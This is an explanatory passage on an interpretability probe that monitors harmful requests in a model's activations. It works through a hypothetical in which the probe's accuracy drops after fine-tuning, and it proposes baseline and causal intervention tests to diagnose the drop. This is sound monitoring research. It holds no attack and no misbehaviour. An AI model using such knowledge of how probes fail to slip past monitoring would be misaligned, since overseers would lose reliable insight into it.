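In a hypothetical example, a developer has a probe that reads one layer of a model and detects harmful requests, which the model refuses. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the probe is right 96% of the time. After the model is fine-tuned, the same probe is right 71% of the time. Refitting the probe on the new model's activations raises its accuracy to 95%.

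The old probe's accuracy could have fallen to 71% for two different reasons. Suppose the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width. If only the direction turned and the cut-off stayed midway between the classes, the turn would have to be about 70 degrees, twice the largest angle Tsatsos measured. A turn of 35 degrees would have left the probe about 91% accurate. Alternatively, the direction may not have moved at all, and every score may have shifted by about 1.85 standard deviations.

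The two causes would produce different errors. After a turn, the probe would be right on about 71% of each class. After a shift, it would be right on nearly all of one class and only 42% of the other. In that case, a new cut-off would restore the old probe's accuracy to 95%.

| Criterion | What the three scores support | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The old probe no longer works as it stands, but the direction may not have changed | Whether a new cut-off is enough |
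| Firing profile | The layer still separates the classes, although the two probes could disagree on up to 9% of requests | Old and new scores, request by request |
| Causal role | Nothing | The effects of changing the feature in both models |
| Algorithm | Nothing | The steps before and after this layer |
| Lineage | Very little | Matches at checkpoints between the two models |

Before relying on the 95%, the developer should find out how well a classifier does using only the words of the requests. In Tsatsos's study, the best such classifier had an AUC of 0.728 on the first set of prompts, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On the second set, one probe's lead fell to 0.03. If a word-based classifier were right 94% of the time in this example, the refitted probe might only be detecting alarming words.

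If the refitted probe passes that check, the developer can resume monitoring with it, and the claim that fine-tuning removed the concept would be wrong. Neither conclusion requires the model to use the feature. Tsatsos didn't test whether the model uses it, so his results concern only what a probe can read.

To test whether the causal role survived, the developer would intervene in both models. In the fine-tuned model, they would shift the activations of harmful requests along the refitted direction until they scored like those of harmless requests, then count how many the model still refused. They would do the same in the original model along the original direction, and repeat both tests with shifts of the same length in random directions. If refusals fell by similar amounts in both models, and by much more than under the random shifts, that would support the claim that the feature has kept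 this part of its role.

If refusals fell only in the original model, the fine-tuned model might have stopped using the feature, or it might read the feature along a direction that the refitted probe missed. To tell which, the developer could replace the layer's whole activation at every token with the one from a matched harmless request. If the model then complied, something in that layer still controlled refusal, and the probe's direction was the wrong one to intervene on.
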